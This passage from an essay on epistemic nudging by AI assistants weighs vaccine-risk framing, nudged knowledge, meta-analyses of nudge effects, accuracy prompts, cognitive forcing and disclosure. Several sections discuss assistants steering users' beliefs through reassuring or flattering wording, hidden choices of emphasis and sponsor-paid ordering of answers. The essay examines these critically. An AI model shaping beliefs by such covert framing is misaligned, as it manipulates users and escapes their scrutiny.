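To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose 100 users ask whether the vaccine is safe, which it is. Sixty weigh the data and conclude that it is safe, however the assistant words its answer. Twenty-five go by how the answer sounds. The other fifteen think the vaccine is unsafe because a doctor they had good reason to trust misinformed them, so they are wrong but not irrational.

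| What the assistant says | Users who correctly believe that the vaccine is safe | Users whose belief is irrational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1 in 1,000 has a severe side effect" | 60 | 25 |
| "999 in 1,000 have no severe side effect" | 85 | 25 |
| The same, plus "as intelligent people like you can see" | 95 | 35 |
| Both figures side by side | 75 | 10 |

If the assistant would otherwise have used the first wording, the second meets both conditions. It raises the number of true beliefs from 60 to 85, and the number of irrational beliefs stays at 25 because the same people judge the answer by how it sounds in either case. The flattering version produces even more true beliefs, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second. It persuades ten of the misinformed doubters by making them feel clever, which is no reason to believe the answer, and the number of irrational beliefs rises to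 35. The assistant had to choose some wording, but it could easily have left out the flattery.

The direction of the framing effect, at least, has experimental support. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier tested almost exactly these two wordings in 2020, and the positive one produced more favourable attitudes to vaccination. However, their participants already supported vaccination, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wording would move doubters, the people a developer would most want to reach.

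The last row of the table is a problem for the defence. When users see both figures, fifteen of the twenty-five think about the numbers instead of reacting to how the answer sounds, while the other ten are still frightened. Compared with the answer that gives both figures, the reassuring wording fails the second condition, because it raises the number of irrational beliefs from 10 to 25. So whether a nudge passes depends on what the assistant would otherwise have said, and a developer who compares a preferred wording only with a bad one will always find that it passes.

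If the fifteen did base their beliefs on the numbers, those beliefs seem rational enough. A defender might reply that they are still sensitive to framing, since either figure alone would have swayed them. But that doesn't mean they were misled when they saw both figures. Framing may be unavoidable in that every answer has some wording, but some wordings may still be more likely to mislead than others.

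The second condition is also surprisingly lenient about nudging people who are already irrational. If the fifteen doubters had been prejudiced instead of misinformed, the flattery would have replaced ten irrational beliefs with ten others, and it would have met the condition. The photographs in Grundmann's murder case would also meet it, because the party members were already ignoring overwhelming evidence out of loyalty. Anyone who objects to the photographs will want nudges to meet more than these two conditions.

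Filtering appears to produce a rational true belief where nudging produces an irrational one, because a user whose assistant leaves out the tragic cases can still reason well from what remains. But filtering limits her freedom to inquire, which nudging does not. It may also produce fewer true beliefs in the long run, since people who discover that someone has hidden side effects from them may turn to conspiracy theories. And the assistant must still word the facts it does present, so the user is exposed to framing as well as omission. These points reduce filtering's apparent advantage, but it remains odd that nudging, the gentler method, is more open to the charge of bypassing reason.

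### Knowledge from unflattering photographs

Grundmann asks whether a nudged belief can be knowledge even if the person holding it has been thoroughly irrational. In the murder case, a party member called Mia has good evidence that John is guilty, but she believes it because of Alicia's photographs, not because of that evidence. Grundmann argues that she may still know he is guilty.

The argument assumes that knowledge is "safe" belief, meaning a true belief formed by a method that could not easily have led to a false one. If Mia's method is "believing whatever unflattering pictures suggest", it is unsafe, because anyone can print unflattering pictures of an innocent man. Grundmann proposes describing the method more broadly, to include things outside the believer's head.

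Grundmann tries to make this plausible with another case. Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. The clock works on even dates, but on odd dates a demon stops it at exactly 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell does the same thing every day and always gets the time right, but he seems to know it only on even dates. Grundmann concedes that not everyone shares this verdict. If it is correct, the clock must be part of Russell's method, because nothing else differs. In the same way, Mia's method could be "believing what Alicia steers me to believe". This method is safe as long as Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to believe the truth, and nudges systematically and effectively. Grundmann adds that Mia must not have undefeated evidence against the belief.

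Matheson and Joly Chock raise several objections. One is the generality problem, which affects all theories of this type. The relevant method could be described as being nudged by Alicia on any subject, being nudged by her about criminal trials, or being nudged by her with photographs. She may be reliable at one and unreliable at another, and the theory doesn't specify which description counts. Another objection is that Mia could "know" that John is guilty without any evidence, as long as Alicia is reliable. Mia would then resemble Norman, a character in a famous example by Laurence BonJour, who is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but from his own point of view the thought comes out of nowhere. Most people deny that Norman's belief is justified.

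Grundmann answers that Norman's belief is not justified because he has a reason to distrust a thought that looks to him like a wild hunch. Besides, some knowledge needs no evidence, such as my knowledge of what I am thinking. Grundmann admits to having no solution to the generality problem and points to attempts by others. Piedrahita and Vermaire argue against Grundmann more bluntly, using the example of a juror who believes that a defendant is guilty because the prosecution has exploited her racial prejudice. Even though the defendant is guilty and these prosecutors only ever use such appeals against the guilty, it is very hard to accept that the juror knows the defendant is guilty.

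Grundmann's theory has the strange implication that whether a user of an AI assistant knows the vaccine is safe depends on facts about the developer that she can't check, such as whether it wants her to believe the truth. If the developer began to nudge carelessly, she could keep getting the same true answers to the same questions but no longer gain knowledge from them. When we trust an expert, what we know similarly depends on facts about her that we may be unable to check, but her testimony gives us a reason to believe what she says, while Alicia's photographs give Mia no such reason.

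Matheson and Joly Chock think that nudged knowledge is also possible under evidentialism, a more traditional view that a justified belief must be based on good evidence. They offer two ways this could work, depending on what "based on" means. On one account, Mia's belief is based on the trial evidence if she thinks that the evidence supports it, whatever caused the belief. The prejudiced juror is again a counterexample, because her prejudice may also convince her that the courtroom evidence is strong. On the other account, the evidence must help to cause the belief, but it need not be the only cause. Few human beliefs have only rational causes, so a belief might still be based on the evidence if the evidence was its main cause and a nudge contributed the rest.

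Piedrahita and Vermaire accept only part of this. They grant that a man who always suspects theft when he loses something can still know that a pickpocket took his wallet if he watched it happen on security footage, because the footage would have convinced him anyway. But they doubt that someone knows something if the evidence leaves her undecided and an irrational influence makes her believe it. Grundmann doubts that evidence plays even a supporting role in cases like Mia's, since the photographs would have persuaded her even without any evidence.

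### Nudges that clear the way for reasons

Grundmann's last remark suggests a way to identify better nudges. If a nudge would have produced the belief without any evidence, the evidence plays no part in producing it. But the enabling nudges described earlier produce a belief only because the person has evidence for it. The first premise of the irrationality argument doesn't apply to them, because they remove a distraction or bias instead of using one.

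The simplest kind is what Piedrahita and Vermaire call a de-nudge, a nudge that cancels another nudge, as when Zuzu removes Ada's distraction. The believer is lucky that someone stepped in, but this sort of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Someone who narrowly avoids being starved of oxygen and then does her maths homework still knows the answers. Matheson and Joly Chock mention the same possibility in passing, and Grundmann calls it interesting but doubts that nudges typically work this way. That may well be true of advertisers' nudges, but a developer can choose which kind to build.

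Levy had earlier defended "nudges to reason", which overlap with this category but include some nudges that supply new evidence. One proposal was for partisan news outlets to publish corrections that go against their own side. Fox News might report, for example, that the stories about Barack Obama's foreign birth were fabricated. Viewers judge a claim partly by its source, and it makes sense to give more weight to a source speaking against its own interest. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy counts a mental process as a proper part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, and the habit of weighing sources plausibly qualifies. Geoff Keeling objected that such nudges fail to respect people's autonomy. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy replied that Keeling had shown at most that certain uses of them *may* threaten autonomy.

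A developer could test whether an assistant's behaviour is an enabling nudge by imagining the same behaviour with the facts reversed. Suppose the vaccine were dangerous and the user had good evidence of this. A behaviour that helps her respond to her evidence should then help her see the danger. Reassuring wording fails this test because it would make a dangerous vaccine sound safe too. Giving both figures side by side passes, as does bolding the most important fact, provided the assistant would be just as ready to bold an alarming one.

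Undoing a loaded question is perhaps the best example of a nudge that can lead to a rational belief. Suppose a user asks, "Why do so many doctors distrust this vaccine?", repeating a phrase from a video. Earlier in the conversation she read a survey in which nearly all doctors said they trusted it, but the question has made her forget the survey. The assistant might begin, "You're asking what doctors think of this vaccine." This tells her nothing new, but it removes the assumption that was keeping her from considering the survey. If she now remembers it and changes her mind, she does so for a good reason. The reply would have worked equally well if the survey had found widespread distrust.

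The reply "In fact, most doctors trust it" is a correction that gives the user evidence directly, whereas the similar reply "Let's look at why doctors are so enthusiastic about it" replaces one loaded assumption with another. The second reply may cancel the original bias, but it does so the way Alicia's photographs do, and it would push the user in the same direction even if doctors were worried.

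Enabling nudges can still be objectionable for other reasons. Piedrahita and Vermaire note that stepping in to help someone reason can be patronising, and that people who always get such help may miss the chance to develop the skill themselves. The assistant can also misjudge what is a distraction. A nurse who asks why so many doctors distrust the vaccine may have spent the week hearing doctors say they distrust it. If the assistant quietly drops her premise, it mistakes her evidence for a bias. It would do better to ask where she heard it.

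## What experiments show about defaults, friction and salience

Removing a loaded question seems likely to help someone reason, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Millions of people have taken part in nudge experiments, mostly on eating, saving and sharing news. But as with organ donation, a nudge can change what people do without changing what they think, so the results may not apply to beliefs.

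### The dispute over the average effect

An influential meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), combined 447 effects from 212 publications. On average, the nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). If the outcome follows a bell curve, the average nudged person does better than about 67 percent of the un-nudged group, compared with 50 percent if the nudge does nothing.

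Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments had a better chance of being published than failures. They called the bias moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe. Their correction combines several statistical models of how results go missing and gives most weight to the models that best predict the published data. It reduced the average effect to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52 percent of the others. The three kinds of nudge fared differently:

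| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | Average effect after correction | What the corrected data suggest about the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information, such as rewording a fact or making it easier to see | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence that it is zero |
| Assistance, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence that it is zero |
| Structure, such as a default | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
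| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |

For all nudges together, the data were about equally probable with or without an average effect, so "no evidence" in the paper's title means that the question is still open. For information nudges, the data were about 34 times as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not. This is discouraging for nudging by AI assistants, since rewording and emphasis are most of the methods available to them. But the experiments measured behaviour, and someone can understand a reworded risk without changing what they do.

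The effects also vary widely around the average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. They point out that if the true average is 0.08, the effects in 95 percent of studies lie between -0.92 and 1.08, although publication bias may account for much of that spread. The methods blog Data Colada argued that any average of such different studies, corrected or not, is meaningless.

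Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes this criticism further. Ninety-one percent of the published effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. When the estimated centre of that curve is near zero, the models imply that about half of all nudges backfire and that researchers left most of those failures unpublished. But the published record would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired.

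That seems right, but another of Replication Index's arguments is weaker. It calculates that even under the model used by Szaszi and colleagues, effects in the intended direction average 0.44. However, the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 of the curve's standard deviation. The standard deviation here is 0.5, which gives an average of 0.4, so the 0.44 figure mostly restates how much nudges vary. It is of little use to a developer who doesn't know in advance whether a new nudge will work in the intended direction. For someone copying a nudge that has already worked, a more useful estimate is that about 72 percent of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact replication.

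Larger reviews haven't settled whether nudges generally work. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, and found an average effect of 0.17 that fell to 0.06 after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a similar analysis of nudges alone, covering more than 1,600 studies. After correction the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges would succeed. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that behavioural interventions against climate change that offer no payment have no remaining effect after correction. General claims about whether nudges work are therefore a poor basis for deciding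 whether to build a particular one into an assistant.

### Defaults

Szaszi and colleagues name only one kind of nudge, defaults, that may reasonably be expected to have large and consistent effects. The figures from Maier and colleagues are compatible with this. Structure nudges, the category that includes defaults, kept the largest effect after correction. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, their effect was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

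*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes a meta-analysis of healthy eating that fits the same pattern. Making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels, which inform people, or attractive graphics, which appeal to their feelings. Nudges seem to work best when they change how much effort something takes.

This strength doesn't carry over directly to belief. Automatic enrolment works because a worker who does nothing ends up with a pension, but no default can make a user believe that a vaccine is safe. An assistant's defaults can only influence beliefs indirectly, by shaping its answers. The developer can make answers long or short by default, or include the best counterargument unless the user asks for a one-sided answer. Inertia then determines what appears on the screen, but the user still has to read it and find it persuasive.

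An experiment on AI data analysis in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) gives some idea of what happens at that second stage. A data set usually allows many defensible analyses, depending on choices such as which outliers to drop, so an AI agent that reports only one may have picked an unusual one. Some participants saw a single AI analysis, and others also saw alternatives. The experiment measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first guess towards what the AI told them. If someone first guesses 20, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 40, the weight is 0.5 because she has moved half the way.

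When participants saw alternatives, they gave less weight to extreme results (an effect of -0.63, which the paper describes as very large). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of all the analyses (an effect of -0.38). However, they found both the material and its presentation more mentally demanding.

This is evidence about belief itself, which is rare in the nudge literature, but the success is qualified because the median analysis may be wrong. When the unusual analysis is right, showing the others would lead people away from the truth. Like a counterargument that an assistant includes by default, the alternatives are also evidence, and only the decision to display them unasked is a nudge. The experiment compared showing one analysis with showing several, so it shows how alternatives affect people who see them, but not how many users would click to open them.

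### Salience

An accuracy prompt is a reminder to think about whether things are true. In the most common version, people rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then see a series of true and false headlines and say which they would share. People often share false headlines that they could identify as false if asked. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who have championed the method, think this is partly because accuracy isn't on people's minds.

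The usual outcome measure is "sharing discernment", which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones. The team pooled all twenty of its own experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants, which removes the usual worry about unpublished failures. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between true and false headlines grew from about 5 points to about 9. As with the cancer screening test, the result sounds larger as a 72 percent improvement than as a gain of four points. Nearly all of the gain came from people becoming about 10 percent less willing to share false headlines. In a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) call the effect small and note that it didn't appear in every study.

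Researchers had disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, the opposing teams worked together to analyze data from 21 experiments with 27,828 participants in 70 ways. The prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but the size of the effect differed significantly by party or ideology in half of them.

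The prompts also have a modest effect outside the laboratory. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw reminders as advertisements. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, a reminder reduced the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6 percent, so about 974 of every 1,000 people who would have shared some still did. In a trial with 75,763 Twitter users, three prompts a day for more than a week reduced misinformation sharing by 3.7 to 6.3 percent.

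These results are all about sharing, and there is reason to doubt that we can learn much about belief from them. The prompts seem to work by getting people to use a judgment they can already make. In fifteen of the team's experiments, a prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated as least plausible. The prompt is therefore something like an enabling nudge for behaviour, since it brings what people share into line with what they would believe on reflection. But if someone's judgment is wrong, the prompt will only bring what she shares into line with her mistaken belief. The prompts also did more for reflective and attentive participants, who were probably not the people most in need of help.

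*Combating misinformation*, a trial of nine interventions with 33,233 Americans, measured belief and sharing separately. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment on both, but this doesn't establish that accuracy prompts in particular improve belief. It would be a little surprising if they did, because a reminder to think about accuracy adds little when people are already being asked "Is this headline accurate?" Similarly, someone who asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe is already thinking about what's true but lacks the evidence.

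Experiments on framing are closer to her situation. But in *Framing messages for vaccination supporters*, Altay and Mercier (2020) recruited only people who already favoured vaccination, and tested how plausible, memorable and shareable they found differently worded statements. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether wording can change a doubter's mind. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, a nudge's success depends on whether it points towards something the person already wanted. If that holds for attitudes to vaccines, we can infer little about doubters from success with supporters.

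A later experiment, which did include doubters, gave 1,222 people in Britain positively or negatively worded information about the side effects of real COVID-19 boosters. Among those who had been reluctant to have a booster, positive wording increased their intention to get one overall. It worked for Moderna's vaccine, the least familiar, but the standard negative wording seemed to work better for familiar vaccines. A developer who told an assistant to use positive wording for every vaccine might therefore put some users off. The experiment again measured intentions, and a person can intend to have a booster without revising her estimate of the risk.

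Repetition has a much clearer effect on belief. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people judge a statement to be truer when they have seen it before, even if it contradicts something they know, and that the first few exposures have the largest effect. An assistant that restates its main point at the end of each answer is probably making that point more believable. But repetition also makes false claims more believable, so it fails the test of imagining the same behaviour with the facts reversed.

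The effectiveness of corrections seems to depend much less on presentation. Experiments reviewed in the same statement suggest that a correction works about equally well whether its tone is rude, friendly or neutral, whether it appears to come from an algorithm or a person, and whether the myth or the fact comes first. Explaining in detail why the claim is false does help. If this applies to AI assistants, developers whose assistant corrects users about vaccines would do better to improve its explanations than to change the order of its sentences.

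### Friction

Friction is a small added effort or delay. In research on AI assistance it usually takes the form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people do some thinking before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a doctor may have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With AI, the aim is to reduce overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. (People can also add friction for themselves, which is a different matter, because they have chosen it.)

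Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on AI advice in 2021. According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forcing reduced overreliance more than the usual approach of having the AI explain its recommendation. But the most effective designs tended to be ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company whose users can quickly switch to a competitor's assistant therefore faces a trade-off between reducing overreliance and keeping its users.

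Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative AI conversations, reviews several of them. In one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's has reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. These people are the most likely to accept an answer without checking it, and are presumably the ones developers add friction to help.

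Forcing may even backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles that language models play in human decisions, reports findings that forcing can make people rely on the machine more, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. It also describes three designs meant to protect users from a language model's false statements, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate". Each pushes users to consider their own decision first. This is probably easier when users are choosing between two diagnoses than when they ask an open question about a subject they know nothing about. Someone with no view about a vaccine can only guess, and the guess may not help her weigh the answer.

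Ghosh and colleagues studied longer AI output, which is closer to what people get from an assistant today. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes. Each came with the AI's plan for the task and a draft based on that plan. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Participants rated how ready the work was, met one of four conditions, rated it again and wrote feedback:

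- A control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- The "assumptions" group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan.
- The "what if" group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group answered both kinds of question.

Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found nothing wrong. The paper's summary says that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, without adding to people's mental workload. That is true, but the only significant differences in accuracy and overreliance were between the assumptions question and the "what if" question. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither question, nor the two combined, did significantly better than the Proceed button.

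A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback at 0.45 times those of the control group. Someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of being right would drop to about 31 percent, which would make the question harmful. But this analysis reverses both the raw ranking of the four groups and the raw comparison between tasks with and without errors, although the paper describes the two rankings as consistent. One possible explanation is that the second analysis swapped accurate and inaccurate answers. In that case, the assumptions question would roughly double the odds of accurate feedback. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

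Users found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question, but those who answered it caught fewer errors. Reported workload hardly differed between the groups. A developer who relied on user ratings to decide which kind of friction to keep could therefore easily keep the less effective one.

It is also unclear how these findings carry over to long conversations. A pause or question that makes someone think the first time may annoy them by the tenth, as repeated alerts seem to annoy doctors. *AI Watchdog* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in multi-turn conversations.

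The same paper mentions a result that points towards removing effort instead of adding it. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations from an AI reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. For the user asking about side effects, this suggests the assistant should link to the exact table in the vaccine trial where the "1 in 1,000" appears. If it linked to a forty-page report instead, she could still check the figure, but she would probably take the assistant's word for it.

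## Whether nudges hide the paternalism they were meant to avoid

A user can ignore the link to the vaccine trial, just as she can ignore an assistant's emphasis or change its defaults, so nudges largely avoid the objection about interference with inquiry. On a strict reading of Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, a nudge that doesn't interfere with anyone's inquiry isn't epistemic paternalism.

Other definitions don't require interference. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, calls a policy paternalistic if it aims, for a person's benefit, to replace her judgment with the policymaker's on a matter that is properly hers to decide. Suppose Martha won't help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will learn more by solving it alone. Mary remains free to do as she likes, but by this definition Martha has acted paternalistically. The reassuring wording is paternalistic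 too, if the developers chose it to settle how worried the user should be. The user is then less likely to notice the paternalism, because nothing interferes with her choices.

### Why a softer influence could be worse

If an assistant refuses to discuss side effects, the user knows that somebody has decided what she may read, and she can complain or go elsewhere. If it instead says "999 in 1,000", she sees the words but not the decision to phrase the risk that way. Nobody consulted her in either case, but only the refusal gives her an obvious chance to object afterwards. Nudging therefore makes the lack of consultation worse than an open refusal does, but probably no worse than silent omission does, since omission leaves nothing on the screen for even an attentive user to examine.

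In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch suggest that shaping choices may be "more insidious" than openly restricting them. They imagine a government flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. If this worked well, they think it might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The resentful driver has at least chosen to buckle up, although the law has limited her options. Applied to assistants, the argument might go like this:

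1. People can contest an influence only if someone can detect it.
2. A choice of wording is harder to detect than a refusal.
3. An influence that nobody contests is more likely to continue when it is mistaken or self-serving.
4. This can outweigh the advantage of leaving every option open.
5. So a softer influence can be worse than a harder one.

The first premise seems right, but the person who detects the influence needn't be the user. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes several ethicists as requiring only that a sufficiently attentive and knowledgeable observer could identify a nudge. A journalist could ask an assistant about forty vaccines and find that it always leads with the good outcome, but checking forty doctors for the same habit would be much harder.

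The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Michaelsen cites a study in which 71 percent of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and two others in which only about a third of participants noticed one. Wording is probably harder to notice than a pre-ticked box, because every sentence has to be worded somehow and most wording isn't meant to steer the reader.

The third premise raises the objection about fallible or self-interested judgment. If an assistant wrongly refuses to discuss a vaccine, users will complain and the developers will learn of the mistake. But hardly anyone will complain if it wrongly emphasizes the good outcome, so the developers may not find out for years. They also have little reason to check if the emphasis pleases an advertiser.

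In his later article, Hausman answers the fourth premise by arguing that nudges have too little power to threaten autonomy seriously. He calls them "small potatoes" compared with stirring up fear and hatred, and cites a trial in which even a package of reminders, social support and financial incentives failed to get patients to take their medication. He is probably right about the effect of one nudge on one person, and the corrected averages from the nudge experiments support this. But if an assistant had 300 million users and its wording misled one in a thousand of them (both figures are invented), it would mislead 300,000 people in the same direction, and none of them would have any particular reason to suspect it. The original argument therefore has some force against weak nudges on a very large scale, though it doesn't show that soft influence is usually worse.

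### Whether nudges survive disclosure

A developer can avoid hiding a nudge by telling people about it, but that honesty may make the nudge less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this using advance directives, the forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they were near death and too ill to speak. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. Half received a form already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and half received one ticked in favour of comfort. Some learned about the defaults beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in the directive again, this time without defaults. (The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027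 in another.)

| Participants and stage | Chose comfort, given the comfort default | Chose comfort, given the prolong-life default | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not warned, first form | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Warned, first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told after the first form, second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The percentages are averages over the five treatments. The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it, although among warned participants the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average. The default did not change people's overall goal, which was comfort for more than three quarters of every group. This suggests that defaults influence people most when their views are unsettled. If wording works the same way, people who ask an assistant a question because they have no view are especially vulnerable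 to it.

The experiment also bears on Levy's claim that defaults work as recommendations. Participants learned from the warning that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked boxes as advice. This is close to Grundmann's test of cancelling the recommendation to see what effect remains, and the default still had an effect of about ten points.

Later studies mostly agree that nudges still work when disclosed. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is doubtful, because two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though another raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when only studies with an un-nudged group were included.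 Some of the disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, so they were partly nudges themselves. Even so, the meta-analysis gives no sign that disclosure generally weakens nudges.

Michaelsen reaches a similar conclusion but points out that many participants may not have taken in the disclosure. In several studies, only about half, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In the two studies where a third of participants noticed the default unaided, a message pointing it out raised that share only to almost 60 percent. There are also exceptions, such as an experiment in which disclosure reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. Timing may matter too, because in some studies people thought worse of whoever had nudged them if they found out only afterwards.

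If nudges still work when users are told about them, developers have little excuse for concealing them. But that would also suggest that disclosure may not give users much control. Someone who knows about a default and still goes along with it may not mind it, or she may be unable to resist it. The experiments can't easily distinguish between these two cases, though Saghai's definition of a nudge depends on the difference.

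It is also unclear whether the findings extend to wording. Of the 117 effects, 103 concern defaults, and only two come from field experiments. The studies measured choices, intentions and opinions of the nudge, not whether people believed something true. Unlike a default, a framing is hard to disclose without partly undoing it. An honest disclosure of the vaccine wording would have to say something like "I've put this in the reassuring way; I could also have said that 1 in 1,000 people has a severe side effect." That gives the user both figures, as did the answer that best avoided irrational beliefs in the earlier example.

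### Reasoning well towards someone else's ends

Parmer argues that nudging can be objectionable even when nudged people reason well. Suppose a grocer places lower-quality, high-profit snacks where shoppers will reach them first, and better but less profitable snacks further along. Many shoppers take the first option that is good enough, which is a sensible way to choose a snack, and they can always keep looking. The grocer's plan works because they check that the snack is satisfactory and then see no reason to look further, so it doesn't depend on their reasoning badly. He is using their ability to guide themselves to get them to buy the snacks he wants to sell.

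People often settle for the first explanation that answers their question. Suppose a vaccine's manufacturer pays for its summary to appear first in an assistant's answer. The summary is accurate and clear, but less informative than an independent one that the assistant links to below. The user reads the manufacturer's summary and stops there because it answers her question. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) counts a statement or action as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The manufacturer could avoid manipulating users in this sense by writing a summary that invites careful thought, and still profit from being first.

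The best reply is that the grocer's aim is at fault, not nudging itself. If he put the better snacks first, he would be using the same method and few people would mind. An epistemic nudge aims to give users accurate beliefs, and most people who ask a question want those too. This reply holds as long as accuracy is the developer's only aim, but a company also wants people to keep using its product and perhaps to buy things through it. The user can't easily tell which aim determined the order of an answer.

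Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, would say that even the benevolent grocer's customers lack full autonomy. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which means having the final say, and non-alienation, which means living according to one's deep commitments. Suppose a man keeps kosher but is tempted by the bacon in his cafeteria, so the owner moves it away from eye level. He can still take it, so he keeps his sovereignty, and by leaving it he stays true to his commitments. But full autonomy requires that he stay true to them *because* the choice was his, and here he left the bacon partly because of where the owner put it. Similarly, an archer who hits the target through a lucky gust of wind has not achieved what she would have by hitting it through skill.

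Enoch's objection is about choices, but it extends naturally to beliefs because Enoch borrows the archer example from a theory of knowledge. Enoch may not welcome the extension, having also drafted a paper called *Epistemic Autonomy May Not Be a Thing*. Applied to beliefs, the objection largely repeats the complaint that nudges bypass reason, though it adds that disclosing a nudge reduces the loss of autonomy without eliminating it.

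Enoch accepts that even a lecturer who tells jokes to keep students listening falls short of this ideal. That may seem to ask too much, but autonomy comes in degrees, people rarely have all of it, and a nudge is wrong on this ground only if the nudger owes the other person something better. Enoch's example is someone who brings up holiday plans only after a good dinner, when their partner is more likely to agree. This may be harmless once, but a relationship that consisted almost entirely of such moments would lack something. A person who asks an assistant a dozen questions a day and always gets reassuringly worded answers is closer to the second case. She has also gone to it for information, which suggests that it owes her more than an advertiser would.

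### Whether nudging weakens judgment

Hausman and Welch mainly object that nudging reduces people's control over their own evaluation and deliberation. They think this would be disrespectful even if it left people's abilities no worse. In *Epistemic Vice and Epistemic Nudging* (2020), Daniella Meehan worries about those abilities, arguing that nudges mask bad intellectual habits instead of curing them and may encourage new ones, such as laziness. The nudged user would then be like Jenny, who still trusted every book after her parents took away her novels.

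Hausman replies that there is only a little evidence that nudges entrench bad habits of deliberation, and that nudging people doesn't prevent anyone from also teaching them. Both points are fair, but the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring in the case of AI assistants. Few people rely on a cafeteria's layout to make most of their decisions, whereas someone might ask an assistant about nearly everything she reads.

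Evan Riley makes a related argument in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice* (2017). Epistemic injustice is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of his race. Riley accepts that individual nudges can be permissible and even respect autonomy, but argues that this doesn't justify a whole programme of them. Institutions that routinely nudge people instead of reasoning with them may deny them the chance to develop and use their critical abilities, which Riley considers a further kind of epistemic injustice. The argument applies well to assistants, since a developer's instruction about wording is a policy covering millions of conversations.

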